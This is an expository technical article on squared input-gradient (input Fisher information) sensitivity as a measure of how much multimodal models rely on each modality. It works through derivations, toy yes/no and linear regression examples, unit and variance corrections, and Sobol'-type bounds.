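# Squared input gradients as a measure of how much a multimodal model relies on each input modality

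## What the measure is and how it is computed

Squared-gradient sensitivity measures how strongly a multimodal model's output responds to small changes in one of its inputs. A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of data, or *modality*, such as images and text, or video and sound. Its design doesn't guarantee that it uses all of them. Given a photograph of a green banana and the question "What colour is the banana?", a model may answer "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow in its training text. People who build or audit the model want to know how much its answer depended on the photograph, which is what *reliance* ordinarily means. Differentiating the output with respect to the photograph is an easy way to investigate this, because the software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives.

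Several lines of research have produced versions of this measure, published as functional Fisher information, gradient share, token influence and sensitivity. Their formulas differ in which output they differentiate, which variables they differentiate it with respect to, and how they reduce the vector of derivatives to one number. Any of these choices can make the result several times larger or smaller.

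### From a picture and a question to a gradient

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, set out the common design of a model that answers questions about pictures. The software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. A separate network, the visual encoder, turns the picture into vectors of the same length. These are the *visual tokens*. The language model takes all the vectors together and computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

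$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of that probability, the *log-likelihood*, is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

Write $x$ for everything the model receives, $x_m$ for the part that belongs to modality $m$, and $y$ for an output. The *input gradient* of the log-likelihood, $\nabla_{x_m} \log p(y \mid x)$, is a vector with one entry for every number in $x_m$. Each entry gives the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that number rises, with the model's parameters held fixed. The squared-gradient sensitivity is the average squared length of this vector:

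$$S_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \nabla_{x_m} \log p(y \mid x) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The *sensitivity share* of a modality is its $S_m$ divided by the sum of $S_m$ over all modalities. Squaring removes the sign, so a pixel that lowers the answer's probability counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

The computation takes five steps.

1. Run the model forward on a picture and a question to get its output probabilities.
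2. Choose an output $y$ and read off its log-likelihood.
3. Run backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure used in training, from that single number all the way back to the inputs.
4. Square the derivatives that belong to modality $m$ and add them up.
5. Repeat for many examples and average.

One backward pass yields the gradients for every modality at once, so measuring the question as well as the picture costs almost nothing extra.

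Each example's gradient has to be squared before averaging, because gradients from different examples point in different directions and can cancel if they are added first. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that popular code libraries add the gradients before squaring, because PyTorch returns only the summed gradient of the network's weights over a batch. This is mostly not a problem for input gradients, since each example in the batch has its own picture and hence its own gradient. But if the code averages the loss over a batch of 32, every input gradient comes out 32 times too small and its square 1,024 times too small.

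### Which output to differentiate

Step 2 hides the choice that matters most. For a model with a softmax at the end, the gradient has a simple form, which *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) derives in a few lines:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y=i \mid x) = \nabla_x z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

The gradient of the chosen output's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. When the chosen output already has nearly all the probability, that average is almost equal to the gradient of its logit, so the difference is close to zero.

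For the same model and picture, the measure can vary widely depending on which answer's log-probability is differentiated. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", and the picture is a single number. Raising that number by one unit raises the "yes" logit by 2 relative to the "no" logit, and the model currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The derivative of $\log p(\text{yes})$ is then $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and its square is 0.04. The derivative of $\log p(\text{no})$ is $-0.9 \times 2 = -1.8$, and its square is 3.24. Using the top-ranked answer therefore gives 0.04, while using the answer in the dataset gives 3.24 if that answer is "no". Drawing the answer from the model's own probabilities gives, on average, $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 3.24 = 0.36$.

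The top-ranked answer is the one a user would normally receive, and using it requires no labels. Using the observed answer ties the measure to the training loss. Sampling from the model, or summing over all outputs weighted by their probabilities, gives the version with the cleanest theory. Statisticians call the version that uses the observed answer the *empirical* Fisher information and the version that uses the model's own distribution the true Fisher information. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a work on compressing language models, describes the empirical version as replacing the model's predictive distribution with a point mass on the correct label, whereas the true version averages over that distribution.

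Averaging over observed answers would be equivalent to averaging over sampled ones if the model's probabilities matched the real frequencies of the answers. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, relies on this to state theorems for sampled outputs and measure with observed ones, but does not claim that the two are equal on a finite sample. Van de Ven tested how the substitution affects accuracy in a related application, a method that protects a network's old skills by penalising changes to weights with large squared gradients. On a sequence of image-classification tasks from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the method reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact average over classes, 83.8% with one sampled class per image and 83.3% with the observed class. The standard errors were around 0.7 points, so the difference between sampling and observing is inconclusive. On an easier set of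 tasks using handwritten digits, the best accuracies were nearly identical.

Van de Ven also found that computing the exact average on only 500 images gave 84.6%, better than either shortcut applied to all the images. For a classifier with ten classes, it therefore seems better to use fewer examples than to approximate the average over outputs. For a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, sampling is almost the only practical option, because the exact sum needs one backward pass per possible token.

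### Which input, and which norm

The gradient for an image can be taken with respect to its pixels or to the visual tokens that the encoder computes from them. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is the visual-token gradient multiplied by the derivatives of the visual encoder. An encoder that amplifies small changes in the pixels will therefore increase the pixel gradient without changing the visual-token gradient. This means that the pixel gradient describes the whole system, including the encoder, while the visual-token gradient describes only how the language model responds to the encoder's output.

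With text, researchers have to differentiate with respect to a token's embedding, a vector of real numbers, because tokens themselves are discrete. The resulting gradient may point in directions that lead to no actual word. For models whose internals are inaccessible, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) instead replaces a token with its nearest neighbour in embedding space and compares the whole distribution of responses before and after. It compares distributions because a model that samples its answers can give two different ones to the same prompt.

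Some variants differentiate the logits instead of the log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues' token influence method takes the derivatives of the logits with respect to each visual or text token and adds up their absolute values (the L1 norm, where the squared-gradient measure uses the square of the L2 norm). It then sums over the tokens in each group, so each group's total depends partly on its number of tokens. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses the logit of the top-ranked next token and averages its gradients along a path from a black image and blanked-out text to the real input. It then computes each modality's share from the absolute attributions of the image and text tokens. Both methods produce a percentage for the image, but neither computes $S_m$.

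Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so logit gradients can differ between models that behave identically. In the toy case, the "yes" logit might rise by 5 and the "no" logit by 3 for each unit of the picture, or they might rise by 2 and 0. The probabilities are the same either way, but the squared derivative of the "yes" logit is 25 in the first case and 4 in the second. The log-likelihood gradient is the same in both cases because any change shared by all the logits cancels out. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) give an example of a shared change in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. After the words "She drank a cup of", something that favours liquids in general raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" together and hardly affects the choice between them. They prove that, for a single token, the expected squared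 derivative of the log-probability equals the variance of the logit derivatives across candidate tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. Their derivatives are with respect to the model's parameters, but the algebra is the same for an input.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) computes a related, unsquared measure, the L2 norm of the gradient of a next-token log-probability with respect to a hidden vector inside a language model. To first order, the log-probability changes by at most this norm times the length of the change to the vector. The norm describes how one particular output responds to a change in the worst direction, while squaring and averaging give a measure of how the entire output distribution responds to a change in a typical direction.

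### What the number means for small random changes

That statement uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let someone add a small vector $\delta$ to the input. The KL divergence from the old output distribution to the new one is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x+\delta)\big].$$

Expanding the second logarithm around $x$ gives a term proportional to $\delta$ and a term proportional to its square. The first vanishes. Since $p \,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the average of the gradient over the model's own outputs is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The toy case obeys this: $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0$. (It is also why the measure has to square the gradients. Averaged over the model's outputs without squaring, they would cancel exactly.)

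For the second-order term, note that

$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - \nabla \log p \,(\nabla \log p)^\top.$$

The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)^\top\big].$$

The matrix $F$ is the *input Fisher information*. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this approximation. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) calls $F$ the local data matrix and omits the factor of one half from the formula, which matters when comparing numbers across papers.

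Now make $\delta$ random. Add independent noise with mean zero and variance $t$ to every coordinate of modality $m$, and leave the other modalities alone. Products of two different coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to $t$, so only the diagonal entries of $F$ for that modality survive. Their sum, the trace of that block of the matrix, is the expected squared length of the gradient. Hence

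$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{t\, S_m}{2}.$$

This is the most exact interpretation of $S_m$. In the toy case, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 ($t = 0.01$) shifts the output distribution by about $0.01 \times 0.36 / 2 = 0.0018$ nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. If the picture's sensitivity is twice the question's, noise added to the picture shifts the output twice as much as equal noise per coordinate added to the question. Whether noise in a pixel equals noise in a word embedding depends on the units used for each. Bell gives the general form, in which noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ produces an expected KL divergence of half the trace of $F\Sigma$.

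$S_m$ is linked to how much the whole output distribution changes only if we compute it from sampled outputs or take the exact average over outputs. If we use the top-ranked answer instead, $S_m$ is still a squared slope, but no theorem connects it to that change.

The name "Fisher information" comes from statistics, where it describes how precisely someone could estimate an unknown quantity from random data. Here the unknown quantity is the input and the data are the model's outputs. A large value means that an observer who knew the model and saw only its sampled answers could estimate the input relatively well. It does not mean that the picture contains much information about the correct answer. *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks* (Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring information of that kind. It studies how precisely an object's position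 can be estimated from noisy camera images, and how much of that information remains after each layer of a network.

For a standard ImageNet picture of 150,528 numbers, the full matrix $F$ would have over 22 billion entries, but its trace can be computed from the squared lengths of gradients without building the matrix. Grementieri and Fioresi show that the rank of the matrix is smaller than the number of classes. To second order, then, small steps change the probabilities of a ten-class classifier along at most nine independent directions in the picture. When Grementieri and Fioresi moved images of handwritten digits along the other directions, the images became visibly noisier, but the classifier still assigned the original digit a high probability. The trace adds up the sensitivity over the few directions that affect the probabilities, but doesn't show which directions they are. Zhang,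 Li and colleagues instead use the largest eigenvalue of $F$, which describes the single most damaging direction. The two numbers are equal for a yes-or-no model because it has only one direction that affects its probabilities.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also point out that the variance behind $F$ shrinks when a model is confident, and they read a small value as a sign of stability. This reading suits their aim of predicting how easily an attacker can fool a classifier with slight alterations. But a small value can mislead as a measure of reliance, because a model's confidence can come from the picture even when the gradient for the picture is small, an effect known as *saturation*.

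The measure is also limited to small changes. Bell's experiments on hidden states, the vectors inside a language model, illustrate how different the effect of a large change can be. In Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, Bell used squared gradients to find the 128 most sensitive directions, out of several thousand, in a middle layer. Deleting the hidden state's components along those directions moved the next-token distribution by only 0.06 nats, while deleting all the other components moved it by several nats. In the older GPT-2 models, the pattern reversed. Bell does not apply the quadratic formula to deletions, because they are not small steps. The Mistral directions came from just 200 examples and proved unstable when Bell split the sample, so some of the contrast may be estimation error. Even so, high sensitivity along a direction clearly does not guarantee that removing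 it will change the output much.

### Answers of several tokens

Many answers run to more than one token, and the log-likelihood is then a sum. So is its gradient. Writing $g_j$ for the gradient of the log-probability of the $j$-th token, given the input and the tokens before it, the squared length for the whole answer is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j g_j \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + 2 \sum_{i<j} g_i \cdot g_j.$$

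The cross terms can be large. If the two tokens of an answer have gradients of 1 and 1 with respect to a one-number picture, the whole answer scores 4. If the gradients are 1 and −1, it scores 0. Adding the tokens' separate scores gives 2 in both cases.

This discrepancy averages to zero over answers sampled from the model. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng prove this for parameter gradients, and the same proof works for input gradients. If token $i$ comes before token $j$, fixing the text before token $j$ also fixes $g_i$. The average of $g_j$ over the model's choices for token $j$ is zero, by the argument that removed the first-order term above. So the average of $g_i \cdot g_j$ is zero for every possible beginning of the answer, and hence zero overall. The expected sensitivity of the sequence is therefore the sum of the expected sensitivities of its tokens.

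KL divergence has the matching property, which is necessary for the small-noise formula to hold for whole answers. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this property for pairs of language models, showing that the divergence between their distributions over texts is the sum of the expected divergences between their next-token distributions, with the preceding text drawn from the first model.

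This argument does not apply to an answer taken from a dataset, or one generated by always picking the top-ranked token, because the average of $g_j$ need not be zero and the cross terms stay. Backpropagating once from the summed log-likelihood of a reference answer then measures something different from backpropagating separately from each token. The second procedure needs one backward pass per token, which is a reason to expect studies to use the first. Because sums grow with length, a model that gives fifty-token answers will also tend to have a higher $S_m$ than one that gives five-token answers, for both the picture and the question. Dividing by the number of tokens or taking the sensitivity share removes most of that effect.

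### Input gradients and parameter gradients

A second family of measures has nearly the same name and formula. Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) give both definitions in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*. The definitions are identical except that the Fisher information matrix differentiates $\log p(y \mid x, w)$ with respect to the weights $w$, while what they call the data information matrix differentiates it with respect to the input $x$.

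Input gradients and parameter gradients can give opposite results. For example, suppose a model's score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ comes from the picture and $x_2$ from the question. The derivative with respect to the picture is the weight $w_1$, and the derivative with respect to that weight is $x_1$. If $w_1$ is zero, the model ignores the picture, and the input gradient for the picture is correctly zero. The parameter gradient is still $x_1$, which is large when the picture is bright. It measures how much the output would change if training altered the weight, so it reflects what the model could still learn.

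Work on *modality balancing*, which tries to stop one modality from dominating training, uses the parameter version. In *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on CREMA-D, a set of audio-video clips of actors expressing emotions. For each modality, they track the squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the encoder's weights, and they call the result the amount of information the modality has acquired. They define it with sampled outputs but compute it with the observed labels. The audio value rises steeply early in training while the video value stays low. Slowing the audio encoder's training during that period raised the accuracy of the video part alone from 35.1% to 49.7%, and that of the whole model from 66.6% to 71.9%. The quantity is evidently of some use for steering training,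 but it doesn't measure how much the finished model's answers depend on the video.

Others doubt that the measure is useful even in training. In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) compared several balancing methods with joining the features of all modalities and training as usual. They did not test the method by Huang and colleagues. With audio and video from the CMU-MOSI collection of opinion clips, the plain method reached 54.9%, and every balancing method did worse, between 47.3% and 53.7%. With text and video, most of the balancing methods gained a little, at most 1.2 points. Kaffeza and colleagues conclude that "gradients are not importance", arguing that these methods confuse how fast a modality fits the training data with how much it contributes to correct predictions.

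Their argument about fitting speed concerns the gradients and losses of training, so it does not apply to input gradients, which describe a fixed model. Their point about correct predictions still applies. When the outputs come from the model itself, the calculation of $S_m$ does not use the correct answer, so an image that pushes the model towards a mistake raises the score just as much as one that pushes it towards the correct answer.

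## A linear regression with two modalities

In a linear regression, the squared-gradient sensitivity has an exact formula. So do the quantities that people might hope it stands for, such as the share of the output's variation that comes from the image. Take a model that predicts the price of a flat from a photograph and an advertisement. Let $v$ be the numbers that describe the photograph, $t$ the numbers that describe the text and $y$ the price:

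$$y = a \cdot v + b \cdot t + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ are the weights, and the Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, with variance $\sigma^2$, is the part of the price that the two inputs don't determine.

### The gradient and its average

For given inputs, the model's output distribution is a bell curve centred on the prediction $a \cdot v + b \cdot t$. Write $r = y - a \cdot v - b \cdot t$ for the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses. The log-likelihood and its gradient for the image are

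$$\log p(y \mid v,t) = -\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \nabla_v \log p = \frac{r}{\sigma^2}\, a,$$

and the squared length of the gradient is $r^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 / \sigma^4$. If the outputs come from the model itself, $r^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, so

$$S_v = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad S_t = \frac{\lVert b \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The residual multiplies both gradients equally, so it cancels in the sensitivity share. The image's share is $\lVert a \rVert^2 / (\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2)$ on every example with a nonzero residual, so one such example is enough to find it. Estimating $S_v$ takes far more data. Half of the sampled outputs give a squared gradient below 0.46 times the average, and the mean over 500 examples still has a standard error of about 6%.

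An example that the model predicts perfectly has $r = 0$ and therefore zero gradient, however large $a$ is. If someone ranked examples by their image gradient, using observed prices, the flats whose prices the model predicted correctly would rank last, and they might conclude that the model did not use those flats' photographs. Using the model's most probable output instead of the observed price is worse in a regression, because that output is the prediction itself. The residual is then always zero, and so is the measure, for every model.

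The second derivative does not have this problem. *Fisher-Information-Based Sensor Placement for Structural Digital Twins* (2026) computes Fisher information from the curvature of the log-likelihood. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, that curvature does not depend on the observed value. Here the total curvature for the image is $\lVert a \rVert^2/\sigma^2$ on every example, including the perfectly predicted ones. In a deep network, the curvature and the squared gradient agree only on average over sampled outputs, and second derivatives take more computation.

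The choice between sampled and observed outputs also matters when the model's noise variance is wrong. Suppose the residuals have variance 1, but the model assumes a variance of 0.25. Outputs sampled from the model give $S_v = 4\lVert a \rVert^2$, four times the value for a model with the correct variance. This increase reflects a real difference in sensitivity, because the same shift in the prediction changes a narrow bell curve more than a wide one. Observed outputs give $1 \times \lVert a \rVert^2 / 0.25^2 = 16 \lVert a \rVert^2$. The extra factor of four arises only because the residual variance is four times the assumed variance. Observed outputs therefore make an overconfident model look more sensitive to both modalities, although the sensitivity share stays the same.

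Many regression networks have no explicit noise variance, and their code differentiates the squared error instead. If the loss is half the squared error, the average squared gradient is $\sigma^2 \lVert a \rVert^2$. Halving the noise variance then halves this score but doubles $S_v$.

### Units and the variance correction

Now let $v$ and $t$ be single numbers, with $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The sensitivities are $S_v = 4$ and $S_t = 1$, so the image has 80% of the total. But suppose $v$ has a variance of only 0.01 across the dataset, while $t$ has a variance of 1. A typical difference between two images changes the prediction far less than a typical difference between two texts. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the prediction is $4 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 1 = 1.04$, and the image contributes 0.04 of it, or about 4%.

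The 80% is correct as a comparison of how the output responds when both inputs change by the same number of units. But for the image, one unit is ten standard deviations, and the dataset almost never contains a change that large.

The units are also arbitrary. If $v$ is measured in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, every value of $v$ becomes ten times larger, the fitted weight drops from 2 to 0.2, and the predictions stay the same. But $S_v$ falls from 4 to 0.04, and the image's share falls from 80% to about 4%. (The new share matches the share of variance because $v$ now has variance 1, like $t$.) Image software routinely stores pixels as numbers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Switching from the first scale to the second divides the pixel sensitivity of an otherwise identical model by 65,025.

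Engineers who combine data from different sensors face the same problem with metres, pixels and radians. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns against comparing raw derivatives and divides each measurement by the standard deviation of its noise (whitening). In one of his examples, two sensors respond identically to the quantity they measure, but one has errors of 2 cm and the other of 10 cm. After whitening, the precise sensor provides 2,500 units of Fisher information and the other 100. Whitening would not fix the flat-price model, which lacks a scale for its inputs. That model has one output with one noise level, which cancels from the share.

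Multiplying each sensitivity by the variance of its input supplies that scale:

$$C_v = \mathrm{Var}(v)\, S_v = \frac{a^2\, \mathrm{Var}(v)}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $C_v = 0.04$ and $C_t = 1$ in any units, because a change of units that divides the sensitivity by 100 multiplies the variance by 100. For an image with many pixels, the formula becomes $a^\top \Sigma_v\, a / \sigma^2$, where $\Sigma_v$ is the covariance matrix of the image data. Summing each pixel's squared derivative times its variance gives the same result only if the pixels are uncorrelated, which neighbouring pixels rarely are.

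The corrected number has a concrete meaning. Replace a photograph $v$ with another one, $v'$, drawn at random from the dataset. The output distribution keeps its width and moves by $a(v' - v)$, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{a^2 (v' - v)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The mean squared difference between two independent draws of $v$ is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$, so the average divergence is $C_v$. In a linear regression, the variance-corrected sensitivity therefore equals the average effect of swapping the image, even though it is computed from infinitesimal changes. The two are equal because the slope is the same everywhere, which is not true of a deep network.

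The drawback of the correction is that $C_v$ depends on the dataset as well as the model. If we apply the same model to a city where all the photographs look alike, $S_v$ stays the same and $C_v$ falls. $S_v$ is preferable for measuring the model's response to a given change in the images, and $C_v$ for measuring how much the images matter in practice. *DSP-Reg* (2026), a method for training networks that cope with unfamiliar kinds of data, applies the same conversion to a network's parameters, multiplying a parameter's Fisher information by the parameter's variance to get its contribution to the variance of the output.

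Information theory offers another unit-free comparison. The conditional information between $y$ and $v$ is the amount by which learning the image reduces uncertainty about the price, for someone who already knows the text. Without the image, the price has variance $a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v) + \sigma^2$. With it, the variance is $\sigma^2$. If $v$ is Gaussian and independent of $t$, the information is half the logarithm of the ratio:

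$$I(y; v \mid t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\sigma^2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + C_v).$$

| Quantity | Image | Text | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, original units | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Sensitivity, image units ten times smaller | 0.04 | 1 | 3.8% |
| Variance-corrected sensitivity, any units | 0.04 | 1 | 3.8% |
| Conditional information, in nats | 0.020 | 0.347 | 5.4% |

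The mutual information always increases with $C_v$, so both rank the modalities in the same order. The information is about half of $C_v$ when $C_v is small, but grows more slowly than $C_v$ as $C_v$ gets larger. In Graf's example, the signal has variance 4 and the noise variance drops from 1 to 0.25. The Fisher information quadruples, but the mutual information only rises from 0.80 to 1.42 nats.

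### What happens when the image is noisy

The weights so far were given, but in practice a model learns them, and it learns smaller weights for a modality that predicts the outcome poorly. Suppose the outcome is $y = u + \varepsilon$, where $u$ is a hidden quantity with variance 1, such as the true condition of the flat, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 0.5. If the photograph shows $u$ exactly, the best weight is 1 and the sensitivity is $1/0.5 = 2$.

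Now suppose that the photograph shows $u$ with added noise of variance 1. The least-squares weight, the covariance of $v$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $v$, is then $1/2$. (Statisticians call this shrinkage *regression dilution*.) The residual $y - v/2$ has variance $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1$, so the sensitivity is $0.25/1 = 0.25$. This is one eighth of its earlier value, because halving the weight divides the sensitivity by four and doubling the residual variance divides it by two.

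Part of that fall again comes from scale, because the noise has doubled the variance of $v$. The variance-corrected sensitivity falls by a factor of four, from 2 to 0.5, and the information falls from 0.55 to 0.20 nats.

The condition of the flat affects its price as much as before. The model relies less on the photograph because it has become less reliable, so a low value here is a sign of a good fit. An auditor who saw only the 0.25 could not tell whether the model was sensibly discounting bad photographs or neglecting good ones.

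The result is different if the photographs become noisy after training, for instance because someone installs a worse camera. The model's weight is still 1 and its noise variance parameter is still 0.5, so its sensitivity with sampled outputs remains 2. With observed outputs, the residual variance is now 1.5, so the sensitivity rises to $1.5/0.5^2 = 6$. The same noisy photographs give 0.25 for a retrained model and either 2 or 6 for the old one.

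It would be easy to confuse these numbers with another kind of Fisher information that appears in work on multimodal learning. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, treat images and texts as noisy linear views of one shared hidden state. Their Fisher information measures how tightly the data pin down the state, and contributions from different modalities add. For the noisy photograph, the information about $u$ is one over the noise variance, or 1. Add a text that shows $u$ with independent noise of variance 0.25, and it contributes 4. The image therefore carries 20% of the information about the state. A well-fitted model weights the two inputs in the same proportion, 1 to 4, but the sensitivities are the squares of the weights, 1 to 16. The image's sensitivity share is about 6%, although the model gives it exactly the weight it deserves. (Two views of the same state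 are correlated, so their variances no longer simply add.)

### Bounds on the share of output variance

For nonlinear functions, some of the link between squared derivatives and variance survives, and the best-developed theory of it comes from engineering. Simulation codes may take minutes to run and have many uncertain inputs, and their users want to know which inputs they can safely ignore. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, study the mean squared derivative of a function $f$ with respect to each input:

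$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

If $f$ is the prediction $a v + b t$, then $\nu_v = a^2$, and $S_v$ is $\nu_v$ divided by the noise variance.

Engineers would usually prefer the *total Sobol' index* $T_i$, the share of the variance of $f$ in which $x_i$ plays any part, alone or in combination with other inputs. It equals the variance that remains in $f$ when every input except $x_i$ is fixed, averaged over the values of the other inputs and divided by the total variance $D$. Estimating it directly requires a great many runs of the code. Derivatives require less computation. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, state that computing all of them by backpropagation takes no more computation than four to six runs.

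Sobol' and Kucherenko prove that if the inputs are independent and $x_i$ is Gaussian, then

$$T_i \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\, \nu_i}{D},$$

with equality when $f$ is linear. The right-hand side contains the same variance correction as before. In the flat-price example it is $0.01 \times 4/1.04$, or 3.8%, which is exactly the image's share of the explained variance.

The proof rests on the *Poincaré inequality*, which limits how much a function can vary if its slope is small on average. A distribution satisfies it if there is a constant $C$ such that

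$$\mathrm{Var}(g(x)) \le C\; \mathbb{E}\left[g'(x)^2\right]$$

for every differentiable function $g$. For a Gaussian, the smallest possible $C$ is the variance. To get the bound on $T_i$, hold the other inputs fixed, apply the inequality to $f$ as a function of $x_i$ alone, average over the other inputs and divide by $D$.

The bound becomes loose when $f$ is nonlinear. For $f = x^2$ with a standard Gaussian input, the variance is 2 and the mean squared derivative is 4, so the bound is twice the variance. The looseness is often tolerable. Sobol' and Kucherenko tried a function of fifteen Gaussian inputs that combines linear, quadratic, sine and cosine terms, and the bound exceeded the true index by 0% to 26%. On a harder test function with eight uniform inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss report a bound of 3.83 for the most important input, whose true share is 0.79. A share can't exceed 1, so that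 bound is uninformative, but the bounds still rank the inputs correctly.

Sobol' and Kucherenko also construct a function whose inputs are ranked incorrectly by their mean squared derivatives. The function adds four uniform inputs and a term that multiplies the first input by the fifth power of the second. The first two inputs each have a total index of 0.289, but their mean squared derivatives are 1.22 and 3.26. The second input's mean squared derivative is larger than the other three combined because its effect is concentrated in steep stretches near the ends of its range.

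An input with a small variance-corrected value must therefore matter little, but one with a large value may also matter little, depending on $f$. Sobol' and Kucherenko also give a lower bound, which says that $T_i$ is at least $c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)/D$ if the absolute value of the slope is at least some $c > 0$ everywhere.

*Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (Gat, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses the Poincaré inequality and the related log-Sobolev inequality to bound how much a classifier's output varies under Gaussian noise, with a separate term for each modality. The paper sets the noise variance from the input's variance but omits the factor $\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$ from the inequality. Without that factor, the inequality holds in general only if the noise variance is at most 1. For a linear function and noise of variance 4, the output's true variance is four times the paper's upper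 bound. The omission also leaves each modality's term dependent on the units of its input.

The correction factor only accounts for units that differ by a constant multiple. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, consider the sum of two standard Gaussian inputs. Each has a mean squared derivative of 1 and accounts for half of the variance, exactly the share the bound gives. They then express each input as a percentile from 0 to 1. The function's values and the variance shares stay the same, but the mean squared derivative becomes infinite because a tiny step in percentile near 0 or 1 corresponds to a huge step in the original input. Image files commonly store brightness on a nonlinear scale too, so the choice of encoding can affect the measure in ways that no single multiplier can correct. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity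 Analysis* (2024) generalises the bound by weighting the squared derivative differently at different input values. With a suitable weight, the percentile version gives the original answer again, but the analyst has to know which weight to use.

The guarantee for small values can also fail. Roustant and colleagues consider an input spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, and rise only in the gap, where there are no data. Its derivative is zero at every input that occurs, yet the input completely determines the output, so no constant $C$ can make the inequality true. Photographs that fall into distinct groups, such as kitchens and gardens, may come close to this. Text is an extreme case, because token embeddings take only a finite set of values, one for each token in the vocabulary. A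 model could have a zero gradient at all of those points and still give a different output for every token.

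## A linear classifier: confident answers, duplicated inputs and suppressors

In a linear regression, the prediction responds equally strongly to a small change in the photograph whatever the photograph shows. A classifier can't behave this way, because its probabilities flatten out as they approach 0 or 1. The simplest case is logistic regression, a softmax over two answers. Suppose it judges whether a flat has a new kitchen, again from a photograph $v$ and a text $t$:

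$$p = p(\text{yes} \mid v,t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a \cdot v + b \cdot t.$$

The score $s$ is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit.

### Why confident answers have small gradients

As $s$ rises, $\log p$ rises at the rate $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ falls at the rate $p$. By the chain rule, the image gradients are

$$\nabla_v \log p = (1-p)\,a, \qquad \nabla_v \log (1-p) = -p\,a.$$

Squaring them and averaging over the two answers with the model's own probabilities gives

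$$p(1-p)^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 = p(1-p)\,\lVert a \rVert^2.$$

The sensitivity $S_v$ is the average of this quantity over the dataset. For a single example, the quantity is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\lVert a \rVert^2/4$, and it approaches zero as the model becomes certain of either answer.

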